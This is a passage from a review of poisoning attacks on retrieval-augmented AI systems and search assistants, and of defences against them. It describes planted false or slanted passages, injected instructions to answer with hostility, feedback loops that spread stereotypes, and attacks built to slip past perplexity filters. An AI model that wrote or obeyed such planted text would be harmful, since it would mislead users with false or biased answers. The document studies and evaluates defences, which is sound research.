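| 5 | 93% | 6% | 125% | 115% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | 132% | 122% |

The DeepSeek model's answers had an average score of 0.060 in either direction before the attack, so a shift of 132% is about 0.08. In the other direction, ten passages shifted both models' answers by about 200%. Llama-3-8B moved by similar amounts. On rewritten HotpotQA questions, five or ten passages shifted the DeepSeek model's answers by 338% to 454%, but the average score before the attack was 0.013, so these shifts are about 0.04 to 0.06. The answers shifted even though the prompt told the models to think critically.

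Much of the shift in answers probably came from missing counter-evidence. Five planted passages pushed nearly all the relevant genuine ones out of the retrieved results, so adding five more had little further effect. Wu and Saxena also tried a retrieval method that favours varied passages. With ten passages planted, this method limited planted passages to between 27% and 29% of the results, and the shift in the DeepSeek model's answers was about 40% smaller. The comparison is rough because the method also retrieved fewer relevant passages when there was no attack.

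The remaining shift somewhat overstates the attack's influence, because the measure ignores direction and so counts ordinary variation between answers as a shift too. This matters most for a single planted passage, where the shifts are smallest.

The passages' accuracy is also less certain than the attack's description suggests. An automatic fact-checker could not assess about 70% of the sentences. Of the sentences it could assess, it supported 73% to 79% in the planted passages and 63% in the genuine Wikipedia passages. The planted text scored no worse than Wikipedia, but the checker is not very reliable, since it disputed over a third of the Wikipedia claims it assessed.

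If all five passages support reopening the tramway, an answer in favour is a fair summary of them. The reader's mistake is to treat them as a representative sample of what people have written, which is a different mistake from accepting 1947.

### Slanted answers fed back into the corpus

An attacker can also use a system's own answers to produce more poisoned text. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that planted documents encouraging social stereotypes. Whenever the system gave a stereotyped answer, the attack generated another document from that answer and added it to the corpus. This is the clearest case of self-generated context among these attacks, because the language model receives text derived from its own earlier output.

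The experiments measured how often GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped option on two benchmarks, BBQ and StereoSet. The rates rose from 5–20% to 50–90% for age stereotypes and from 25–35% to 50–55% for racial stereotypes.

These results don't show what the feedback loop contributed, because Wang and colleagues compared their full attack with two simpler ones but did not run it without the loop. On positive questions about gender, such as who performs well in maths, GPT-4o-mini chose the stereotyped option 33% of the time without an attack. The rate was 57% with biased documents alone, 75% with planted instructions and 80% with the full attack. Many of the reported rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 questions per condition. If so, the gap between 75% and 80% amounts to less than one question.

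The attack also altered the vectors that the retriever uses to represent documents, which someone who only posts a web page couldn't do. This may not have been necessary, since on StereoSet, planted documents appeared in the results for every query even with BM25, which doesn't use such vectors.

If the loop does strengthen the attack, self-preference is only one possible reason. Each round also adds another document supporting the same claim, so repetition or the loss of opposing passages could explain it too. Self-preference nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues held the content constant, which makes the other two explanations more likely.

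### Hostile answers

Sui and colleagues gave CtrlRAG a second goal of making the system's answers hostile. For this goal, they replaced the false claim in the planted passages with an instruction to answer as someone opposed to the subject and express a particular emotion, which makes this indirect prompt injection.

The questions called for opinion or description, such as who Supergirl is. A Google tool scored the sentiment of each answer from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). With CtrlRAG, average scores ranged from −0.04 for Claude 3.5 to −0.68 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's answers averaged −0.34 with CtrlRAG, compared with 0.14 when PoisonedRAG's method was used with a simpler hostile instruction. An accurate answer about a war could also score below zero.

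In a separate test without a retriever, removing the emotional element and keeping only the hostile role raised GPT-4o's score from −0.26 to −0.12. The simpler instruction scored 0.17, so the role may have mattered more than the emotion. The emotional element also made passages harder to retrieve. The retriever returned 64% of the first drafts with it and 79% of those without it.

This is a rare direct test of an emotional element in planted text, but it concerns the tone of the answer, not whether an emotional passage would make a reader more likely to say that the tramway opened in 1947.

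### The same attack in different papers

Success rates for the same attack vary widely between papers, so they are not a reliable way to rank these attacks. The table shows the ranges two papers reported for three attacks on the same three datasets, with one planted passage per question.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | *ToxicRAG* |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, blunt | 84–98% | 28–58% |
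| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–97% | 55–77% |

The two sets of rates also differ in how the attacks compare with each other. The two versions of CorruptRAG did about equally well in the original tests, but in *ToxicRAG* the rewritten one led by 26 points on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B. *ToxicRAG* used different reader models and much smaller corpora. It also excluded questions for which the reader gave the false answer even without the attack.

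Similar success rates from different tests can also be misleading. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% of questions with one planted passage in Zhang and colleagues' test and on 54% with five in Sui and colleagues' test. The difference doesn't measure the effect of the four extra passages, because the two tests chose their questions differently. Zhang and colleagues chose questions at random, while Sui and colleagues chose questions that closely matched passages already in the corpus, so planted text faced stronger competition for a place in the results. They did this because attacks on random questions succeeded so often that it was hard to tell the methods apart.

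An attack's success also depends on how the system prepares documents. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested four earlier attacks in a system that splits documents into pieces of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and retrieves three of them. A split can separate the part of a planted passage that resembles the question from the false claim. AuthChain was the most successful of the four, but with Llama3-8B as the reader it misled the system on only 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books. It had reached 83% on Natural Questions in *ToxicRAG* and about 38% in *PURPOSE*, which used newer readers. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%, a much larger drop than Zou and colleagues had found with five planted passages.

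Hu and colleagues were also promoting their own attack, which reached 88% in the same test. Each paper's new attack comes first, or ties for first, in nearly every comparison. Designers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than a rival's. Comparisons within one paper are still more informative than comparisons across papers, because they use the same reader and scoring. The most convincing ones also hold retrieval equal, as Zhang and colleagues nearly did.

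### All four tendencies together

None of these attacks exploits all four tendencies. CtrlRAG's false-answer attack uses machine-written text and repetition, while ToxicRAG uses machine-written text and claimed agreement. CtrlRAG uses emotional instructions for a different purpose, and none of the attacks offers a reward. The idea that the four tendencies would reinforce one another in a single passage is therefore based on separate findings about each.

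The effects in those findings can't simply be added together. The blunt version of CorruptRAG already misled GPT-4o on 89% of Natural Questions items, so another cue could add at most 11 points there. Another cue can also weaken the attack. Emotional wording might make the retriever less likely to return the passage, as it did with CtrlRAG's first drafts, and a promised reward could turn a false claim into an instruction that a detector would recognise.

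A direct test would need 2⁴ = 16 versions of each passage, one for every combination of the four cues, including none. With 100 questions, that is 1,600 passages. Human writers would have to write half of them, following the same instructions as the language model, which may be the most expensive part of the experiment.

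## Evidence from search assistants in public use

The researchers who designed these attacks mostly tested them on systems they had built. A public assistant searches the live web, where a planted page competes with other pages on the subject, and the company that runs the assistant can change it at any time. Evidence about public assistants comes from people who planted pages and checked how the answers changed, from audits that tested chatbots with known falsehoods, and from campaigns run for political or commercial ends.

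### Pages planted as a test

In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, according to his account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He said both companies told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. Germain wanted a striking story and picked a subject that nobody else had written about, so his test shows that a single page can mislead these systems but doesn't measure how often this happens.

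In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of ChatGPT and Perplexity before and after publishing false pages. Some questions were about invented people, for whom the researchers had also written the original "true" pages. Others were about details of rare species, such as the shape of a frog's snout. The prompt told the assistants to compare sources and prioritize reliable ones.

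| Subject | Assistant | False pages retrieved | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

The false pages about species did less damage partly because the assistants retrieved them less often. ChatGPT retrieved a false page for 20% of its answers and got 15% of its answers wrong. If all the errors came from answers for which it had retrieved a false page, it got 75% of those answers wrong. The same calculation gives 96% for invented people. However, the accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 questions per category, so the 75% may represent three answers out of four. Some of the lost answers were not false, such as Perplexity's answer about the frog, which became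 a statement that sources disagreed.

A larger experiment included a subject that people already write about. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published 27 articles in April 2026 on sites that AI search services often cite. Every day for a week, they then questioned ten services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and six Chinese services. Each article contained *markers*, distinctive phrases or figures that would show up in an answer that drew on the article. The rates in the table start from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

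| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Matter of opinion with existing coverage | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

Over the week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker, which shows that an article's content reached the answer but doesn't show that the answer endorsed it. The opinion articles had little effect, which suggests that existing pages offer some protection. But the product was also new to the web, and most services ignored it. The questions about it were requests for recommendations and comparisons, which the services may have been able to answer with real products. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of existing coverage from that of the topic or the type of question.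 In a follow-up with ten more invented topics and three posts on each, nine topics reached at least one service.

In June 2026, Reddit users invented a story that Vice President Vance had bitten President Trump and infected him with rabies. They supported it with fake posts, screenshots and a sham website, and AI search tools repeated it, according to *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site. Tom's Guide described one result in the headline *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Even a claim about someone as widely covered as Trump can lack opposing sources, since presumably nobody had published a page saying that he didn't have rabies.

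### The Pravda network

The best-documented campaign involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few readers; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit inferred that the intended audience was language models and called the tactic *LLM grooming*. The term covers getting text into a model's training data as well as getting it retrieved, though only retrieved text poisons a retrieval system.

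NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports the most widely cited audit. The company, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Moscow network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a deliberate attempt to produce misinformation. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Trump's social media app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

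Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. NewsGuard attributes the false answers to the network's flooding of search results and web crawlers. But only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore contained no such link. Some of the chatbots don't show sources, so the network may have influenced some of these answers, but the audit can't show how many.

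In an earlier test, NewsGuard gave ten chatbots 57 prompts based on claims from a set of fake local news sites and found a similar rate of 32%, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). The rate may therefore depend as much on the style of the prompts as on any one network. NewsGuard offers AI companies more detailed versions of its audits, so it may profit from attention to the problem.

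*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reports a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, running four sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The researchers are academics and declared no competing interests.

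The two audits differ too much for the gap between 34% and 5% to show an improvement. Alyukov and colleagues used only five of NewsGuard's prompts and tested four chatbots instead of ten. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a note of caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for treating repeated and flagged claims alike, using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it gives researchers prompts on request.

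A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the claim was true. NewsGuard supplied the claims and fact-checks and questioned six chatbots in mid-July 2026, and NPR scored the answers. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. Claims went unchallenged less often in their answers than on the first page of ordinary search results.

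The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries usually refuted the claims, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many "failed" answers gave useful context, and DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

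### Too many false pages or too few true ones

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the false answers come from *data voids*, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. They think a chatbot cites a Pravda site because it finds little else, not because many pages repeat the same claims. NewsGuard holds that such repetition can outweigh accurate pages.

If gaps cause the false answers, a false answer should be likely when the web has 1 false page and no true pages on a question, and unlikely when it has 20 false pages and 5 true ones. If flooding is the cause, a false answer should be much more likely with 20 false pages and 5 true ones than with 1 false page and 5 true ones. The most useful test would therefore be to add false pages on a well-covered question while keeping the true pages fixed. Another would be to track how often false answers occur when the first fact-check appears. If they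 drop sharply while the number of false pages is still growing, a gap was probably the cause.

The public evidence fits the gap explanation better. Germain's single article was enough when nothing contradicted it. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 Pravda citations came in response to narrow prompts, and the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely refuted claims contained none. The number of prompts is small, however, and the researchers did not count the true and false pages available for each.

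The effect of volume is less certain. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles on each of six invented topics, all on the same site. The ten services cited the single article 24 times and the set of 20 articles 128 times. Each topic had a different number of articles, so differences between the topics may explain part of the increase. Each service answered five questions per topic, which gives 50 answers per topic if the researchers asked each question once. In that case, the number of answers citing an article could have risen from 24 to at most 50, and the rest of the increase must have come from answers that cited several articles. The counts also don't show whether the extra articles made the answers more likely to accept the claim.

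The site a page appeared on sometimes mattered more than the number of pages. In five comparisons, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that the services often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. The less-cited sites needed at least 20 articles to appear at all, and 40 articles on a blog the researchers hosted had no effect within a week. A single article was enough on Germain's personal site, perhaps because his question was so specific or because search engines had already indexed the site.

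A second journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, later published a page claiming the hot dog title for herself, but the assistant still named Germain. Germain thinks this was because other pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false. This resembles a repetition effect, but the greater age of his page or the BBC's prominence could also explain it.

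Both explanations can also be true of the same campaign. A network that publishes millions of articles on thousands of subjects will probably have a page on many questions that reliable publishers have ignored. Each of those pages could succeed without any repetition effect. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network republishes material whether or not Western media have covered it, so it doesn't seem to be targeting gaps. That is evidence against a deliberate strategy of filling gaps, but untargeted publishing can still fill them.

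Other reports also suggest that both the scarcity of reliable sources and the abundance of unreliable ones matter. NPR cites a working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack, which found more errors where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard wrote in its June 2025 monitor that reliable information was often scarce or late during breaking news, and that repetition drowned it out.

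### Paid promotion

Companies also pay for a service called *generative engine optimisation*, which produces pages intended to influence AI search. Its clients may only want accurate publicity, but the service can also spread falsehoods. Liu and colleagues paid one provider $14 to promote an invented research method. The provider published 13 posts across five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that had appeared nowhere before the purchase.

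This single purchase can't show how often such services succeed. The researchers found 13 providers advertising this kind of work, but the providers' claims about their results are marketing. Germain also says he found assistants repeating companies' self-promotion on health and financial questions, including reviews of a medical product based on a fake study.

### What outsiders can't see

Outside researchers usually see only the pages an assistant cites, not all the passages it retrieved, and the number of citations evidently varies a great deal between tests. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, while Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers. In March, using different questions, Liu and colleagues had counted 12.6 citations per question for ChatGPT and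 10.0 for Perplexity.

Citations don't reliably show which pages influenced an answer. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but used none of their markers. An assistant can also use a page without citing it. NPR mentions a study that found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Without a list of the retrieved passages, an auditor can't tell whether a false page failed to affect an answer because the retriever missed it or because the reader model rejected it.

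For the same reason, these tests can't show which of the four tendencies, if any, contributed to a false answer. Liu and colleagues drafted all their articles with ChatGPT and gave them all signs of authority, such as statistics or quotations, but didn't publish otherwise identical articles without these features for comparison. None of the other tests isolated the effect of machine authorship or claimed agreement, and none examined emotional wording or promised rewards.

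It is also unclear how many people have believed a planted claim. Auditors choose questions likely to expose failures, journalists are more likely to report a hoax that worked, and only the companies know how often users ask such questions. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) is one of the few accounts from a user. Elliott, a ProPublica reporter, briefly thought he had missed something major in a story because Google's AI answers had drawn on a real company's fictional website.

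## Defences and what they cost

An operator can't stop people from publishing false pages about the Varnholt tramway, but can control which passages reach the reader and how the reader uses them. However, filters drop true passages along with false ones, cautious systems refuse questions they could have answered, and nearly every defence takes extra time. A low attack success rate means little without the system's accuracy on clean questions, because a system that always replied "I don't know" would never repeat a planted claim.

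### One vote per passage

An ordinary reader model sees all its passages together, so one persuasive passage can affect how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, the system combines them by vote.

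Giving each passage one vote limits the effect of any cue inside it, and the system doesn't have to recognise the cue. A writer can repeat the date 1947 ten times, claim that thirty historians agree on it or lament that people have forgotten it, and the passage still gets one vote.

An attacker does best by giving every planted vote to the wrong answer that already has the most support. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

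R > W + p

Here R is the number of genuine passages that lead the reader to the right answer, W is the largest number of genuine passages that lead it to any one wrong answer, and p is the number of poisoned passages.

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about the tramway, of which three are poisoned and five lead the reader to 1931. If the other two genuine passages give no date, 1931 wins by five votes to three. The attacker can force a tie at five only if those two share a wrong date, by adding three votes to it. If five passages are poisoned and only four lead the reader to 1931, the attacker's date of 1947 wins by five to four, even if no genuine page supports it.

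The vote therefore works only if correct votes outnumber planted ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any method that relies only on the passages, since a person with no other knowledge couldn't tell which side was right either. Correct votes may also be scarce. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, most questions had fewer than three correct passages in the top five, so two planted passages could often tie or win.

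Voting also counts agreement as evidence even when the sources aren't independent. Three reprints of one forum post get three votes. If three old pages name a museum's former director and one new page names her successor, the system answers with the former director.

A simple vote doesn't work for written answers because it would count "1931" and "the line opened in 1931" as different answers. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords that appear often enough, and the model answers the question again from those alone. With ten answers, a keyword had to appear in at least two, so a single planted passage couldn't introduce a new one. For longer texts, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word when it reads each passage separately.

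Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten passages from Google Search for each question. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news. The table shows results for Llama2-7B with the keyword method for short answers.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed correct with one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|
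| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

The last column is a mathematical lower bound that holds for any text the attacker could put in the poisoned passage. Real attacks did much less damage than the bound allows. On the short RealtimeQA questions, a PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 76% of the time against ordinary RAG and 11% against RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of planted instructions, the category that includes a promised reward for a specific answer, from 93% to 10%.

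Measurements of RobustRAG's effect on accuracy and response time differ. Xiang and colleagues found that it lost little accuracy on clean questions in most tests and took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that RobustRAG lowered accuracy on clean questions by 7 to 31 percentage points and took 11 to 12 times as long. Some of that loss occurred because HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages and no single passage may be enough, but this doesn't explain GPT-4o's fall from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions. The difference in response times may depend on whether the system makes its separate calls to the model in parallel.

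An operator can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by having the reader process passages in small groups. In one test with Mistral-7B, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss. However, grouping weakened the guarantee, because one poisoned passage could then corrupt the answer from its whole group.

### Removing passages that look alike

An attacker who plants several passages for one question tends to produce similar ones, so TrustRAG, a defence designed by Zhou and colleagues, sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embedding vectors and looks for an unusually tight one. Before it discards a cluster, it checks how many words the passages share, to avoid losing genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

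In a second stage, the model writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question and compares it with the remaining passages. It then answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success against Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages.

| Planted passages | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
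| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering worked well against two or more planted passages but poorly against one, because a single passage has no near-copies to be grouped with. In that case, most of the protection seems to have come from the second stage, which compares passages with the model's own knowledge. Astute RAG, an earlier method that also makes this comparison but does no clustering, was almost as effective. With GPT-4o and one planted passage, it cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 39% to 6%, and TrustRAG cut it to 4%.

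On clean Natural Questions items, clustering alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 71% to 65%, while both stages together raised it to 82%. The full system took about twice as long as ordinary RAG. The gain is worth the extra time, but Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any passage. If a model learned nothing in training about a subject, such as the Varnholt tramway, it has nothing to compare with a planted page. If the facts have changed since training, the same comparison could lead the model to reject a true correction.

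But memory may be only part of the explanation. On HotpotQA, Llama answered only 38% of the questions unaided, yet TrustRAG reached 67% with five planted passages. Writing out background before answering may help the model recall more, or the planted passages may have contained some useful facts.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the entire corpus before retrieval and filters out groups of documents whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Both methods may also remove genuine pages on a narrow fact, because these can resemble one another too, and similarity alone doesn't distinguish them from pages planted by a campaign.

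The loss depends on whether the similar pages are independent. If three pages that give 1931 are copies of the same text, removing two of them costs no evidence. If they are independent and each has a reliability of 0.7, they outweigh one planted page that gives 1947 by

(7/3)³ / (7/3) = 49/9

which makes the probability of 1931 about 0.84. A filter that keeps only one of the three lowers it to 0.5. An attacker could then gain from a defence against repetition without repeating anything.

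Removing exact or near-exact duplicates is safer, since long passages shared between pages are usually copied. But paraphrasing easily evades this defence, and the software that Metales and colleagues used never detected paraphrases.

A gentler method makes each passage compete with those the system has already chosen. *Maximal marginal relevance* (MMR) selects passages one at a time by the score

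λ · Sim(Q, T) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(T, T′)

where Q is the question, T is the candidate and T′ runs over the passages already chosen. With λ at 0.5, a near-copy that scores 0.90 for similarity to the question and 0.95 for similarity to a chosen passage gets −0.025. A less relevant but more distinctive passage, with 0.70 and 0.40, gets 0.15 and takes the place.

Wu and Saxena tested MMR against their one-sided but supposedly accurate passages. When they planted five passages for one side of a question, MMR cut the planted share of the results from 93% to 22%. But even with no attack, it cut the share of relevant genuine passages from 64% to 34%, because relevant passages tend to resemble one another. With a single planted passage, MMR made matters worse. The planted share stayed at 19%, because MMR rewards variety and so favours a lone dissenting passage, whether it is a valuable exception or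 a plant. The relevant genuine share fell from 54% to 22%, and the shift in the DeepSeek model's answers grew from 67% to 89% of its usual score.

### Sources and stances

Checking *provenance*, the record of who published a passage and where its content came from, could help a system distinguish pages that share a source from pages that agree independently, which similarity filters can't do. If an operator knew that three pages all took a date from one forum post, the system could count them as one source and still count three independent pages as three. Provenance checks could also limit the effect of claimed agreement, since a sentence saying that thirty historians agree would count for little unless the system could trace it to something the historians had written.

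There is little evidence for this. Filtering by source authority improved answers in *AuthorityBench*, but authority measures a publisher's standing, not whether two publishers share a source. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) recommends authority records, outside databases and cryptographic signatures as remedies for coordinated planting, but only as future work. A signature would prove who published a page, not that the page is true. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on timestamps or search rankings, because attackers can manipulate both.

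A strict authority filter would also drop the forum posts and amateur websites that may be the only sources on a small-town tramway. The filter would remove the risk of a false answer about the tramway from the web, but the system would almost certainly find no answer there.

Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, looks for passages that are unusually relevant and also lean the same way. It places each candidate on their polarization axis and ranks the candidates by similarity to the question. It then finds the similarity cut-off where the distributions of stances above and below differ most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. BiasDef treats the passages above the cut-off as suspects and clears those whose stance doesn't fit the group. It then searches below the cut-off for passages whose combination of stance and relevance resembles that of the suspects.

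Wu and Saxena report that this method reduced the bias in answers more than 6.2-fold. It depends on planted passages being both more relevant and more extreme than genuine ones, which held for 75% to 78% of those they generated. They don't present it as a defence against every kind of poisoning. It could also misfire when the evidence really is one-sided, as on a settled scientific question, because the most relevant genuine passages would agree with one another and might look planted.

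### Checking claims against one another

Yu and colleagues built a system in which the model that writes the answer never reads the retrieved passages. Another model, the Extractor, reads them and reduces each claim to a short record. In their example, a sentence saying research demonstrates that the herb coltsfoot supports sleep becomes three entries: coltsfoot, supports, sleep. The Auditor then compares the claims, the Gate decides whether enough evidence remains, and the answering model writes from the approved claims.

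The short records remove emotional wording and put a direct machine-written sentence in the same form as a clumsy human one, so a planted passage loses several possible advantages. But the Extractor still reads the original text, so the wording could influence what it records.

The Auditor gives each claim a risk score:

Risk = I · (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with a risk score above 0.65. If a single planted page gives 1947, S might be 0 and I might be 0.9, so the claim scores 0.9 and is rejected. But if the museum's page is the only one that gives a date, 1931 gets the same score and is rejected too. If five planted pages all give 1947, S is close to 1, so the risk score is close to 0 and the claim passes.

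Yu and colleagues first tested a defended RAG system against single planted passages in the style of Confundo, an attack designed to survive document splitting. Across five sets of 50 questions, the defence cut the attack's average success rate from 27.5% to 2.1%. However, the defended system refused 40% of clean questions. It was right on 78% to 86% of those it answered, compared with 46% to 67% for ordinary RAG, which answered everything. Counting refusals, it answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much.

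In a further test, five planted passages per question presented the false claim as a correction, as CorruptRAG does. On 50 questions from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 62% to 26%. The basic comparison between sources failed because the five passages agreed with one another. The remaining protection came from an added check of whether a claim was plausible given what the model already knew. In a related test with mutually supporting passages, that check lowered the success rate from 46.9% to 26.5%. On Natural Questions, where the model presumably knew more of the answers, the rate fell from 10% to zero.

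These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval around 26% of 50 questions runs from about 16% to 40%. The 2% success rate on SciFact against the Confundo-style passages may also be low by chance, since Yu and colleagues report that it ranged from 2.0% to 26.5% across samples of questions.

Yu and colleagues' test of their system's components suggests that keeping raw text away from the model that writes the answer does little without the Auditor's cross-source check, although they credit this separation for the system's success. When they removed the Auditor but kept the separation, the attacks' average success rate rose from 6% to 41%. That is higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG in the main test, though the two tests may not have used identical conditions. Passages that agree with one another defeat the cross-source check.

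The same tests suggest that defences may not transfer well. Against the Confundo-style passages, TrustRAG averaged 26.0%, hardly better than no defence, and RobustRAG averaged 14.3%. Both had done far better in their designers' experiments.

### Suspicious text

A filter could instead look for signs that an attacker wrote the passage. Such filters usually measure perplexity, assuming that text tuned to fool a retriever will read unnaturally. Zhou and colleagues found that the perplexity of planted and genuine passages overlaps considerably, so no threshold separates them well.

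*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack designed to keep planted passages fluent. Their average perplexity was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. A filter that rejects passages with perplexity above 50 caught 94.2% of the passages from an earlier, less fluent attack but only 8.7% of Qian's. It would also have discarded somewhat under 5% of genuine passages, since about 95% of them scored below 48.6. Two other, more elaborate detectors caught 31.6% and 34.2% of Qian's passages. People flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, along with 7.3% of the genuine ones.

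These filters look for awkward text, but machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so lowering the threshold would not help. A detector of machine authorship would target the right property, but many genuine pages now contain some machine-written text, so removing everything a machine wrote would also remove true pages. It would also miss a careful human forger, which matters because the earlier experiments suggest that readers respond mainly to directness and completeness.

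### Several layers at once

Qian also tested three defences in combination, with one planted passage per question and Llama-2-7B as the reader. The defences were a re-ranker, a *hybrid* retriever that matches words as well as comparing embedding vectors, and a vote like RobustRAG's. The first two affect retrieval. The table shows results on Natural Questions. The fourth column is the third divided by the second, assuming that an attack succeeds only when the retriever returns the planted passage.

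| Defence | Planted passage retrieved | Attack succeeded | Success when retrieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, five passages | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% | 1× |
| Re-ranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% | +0.12 s |
| Hybrid and re-ranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% | +0.12 s |
| Vote, five passages | 76.8% | 38.2% | 50% | 5× |
| All three, five passages | 54.7% | 25.6% | 47% | 6× |
| Vote, ten passages | 84.6% | 31.4% | 37% | 10× |
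| All three, ten passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 32% | 11× |

The retrieval defences lowered the retrieval rate but barely changed the conditional success rate, while voting did the reverse. The two therefore combine well, and a re-ranker that adds about an eighth of a second is worth having even though most attacks still succeed against it. Increasing the number of passages from five to ten nearly doubled the time the full set of defences took and prevented only four more attacks in a hundred.

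The condition R > W + p explains how a single planted passage could win half the time despite voting. One poisoned passage is certain to lose only if the right answer leads every other wrong answer by at least two votes. When most genuine passages don't answer the question, or give scattered answers, one confidently worded false passage can win.

Qian's comparison covers success rates and time but not accuracy on clean questions, so it doesn't show how many correct answers an operator would lose by using the combined defences. The reader model is also old and small. A stronger one would probably extract the right answer from more of the genuine passages, which would make the vote safer.

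### Warning the reader

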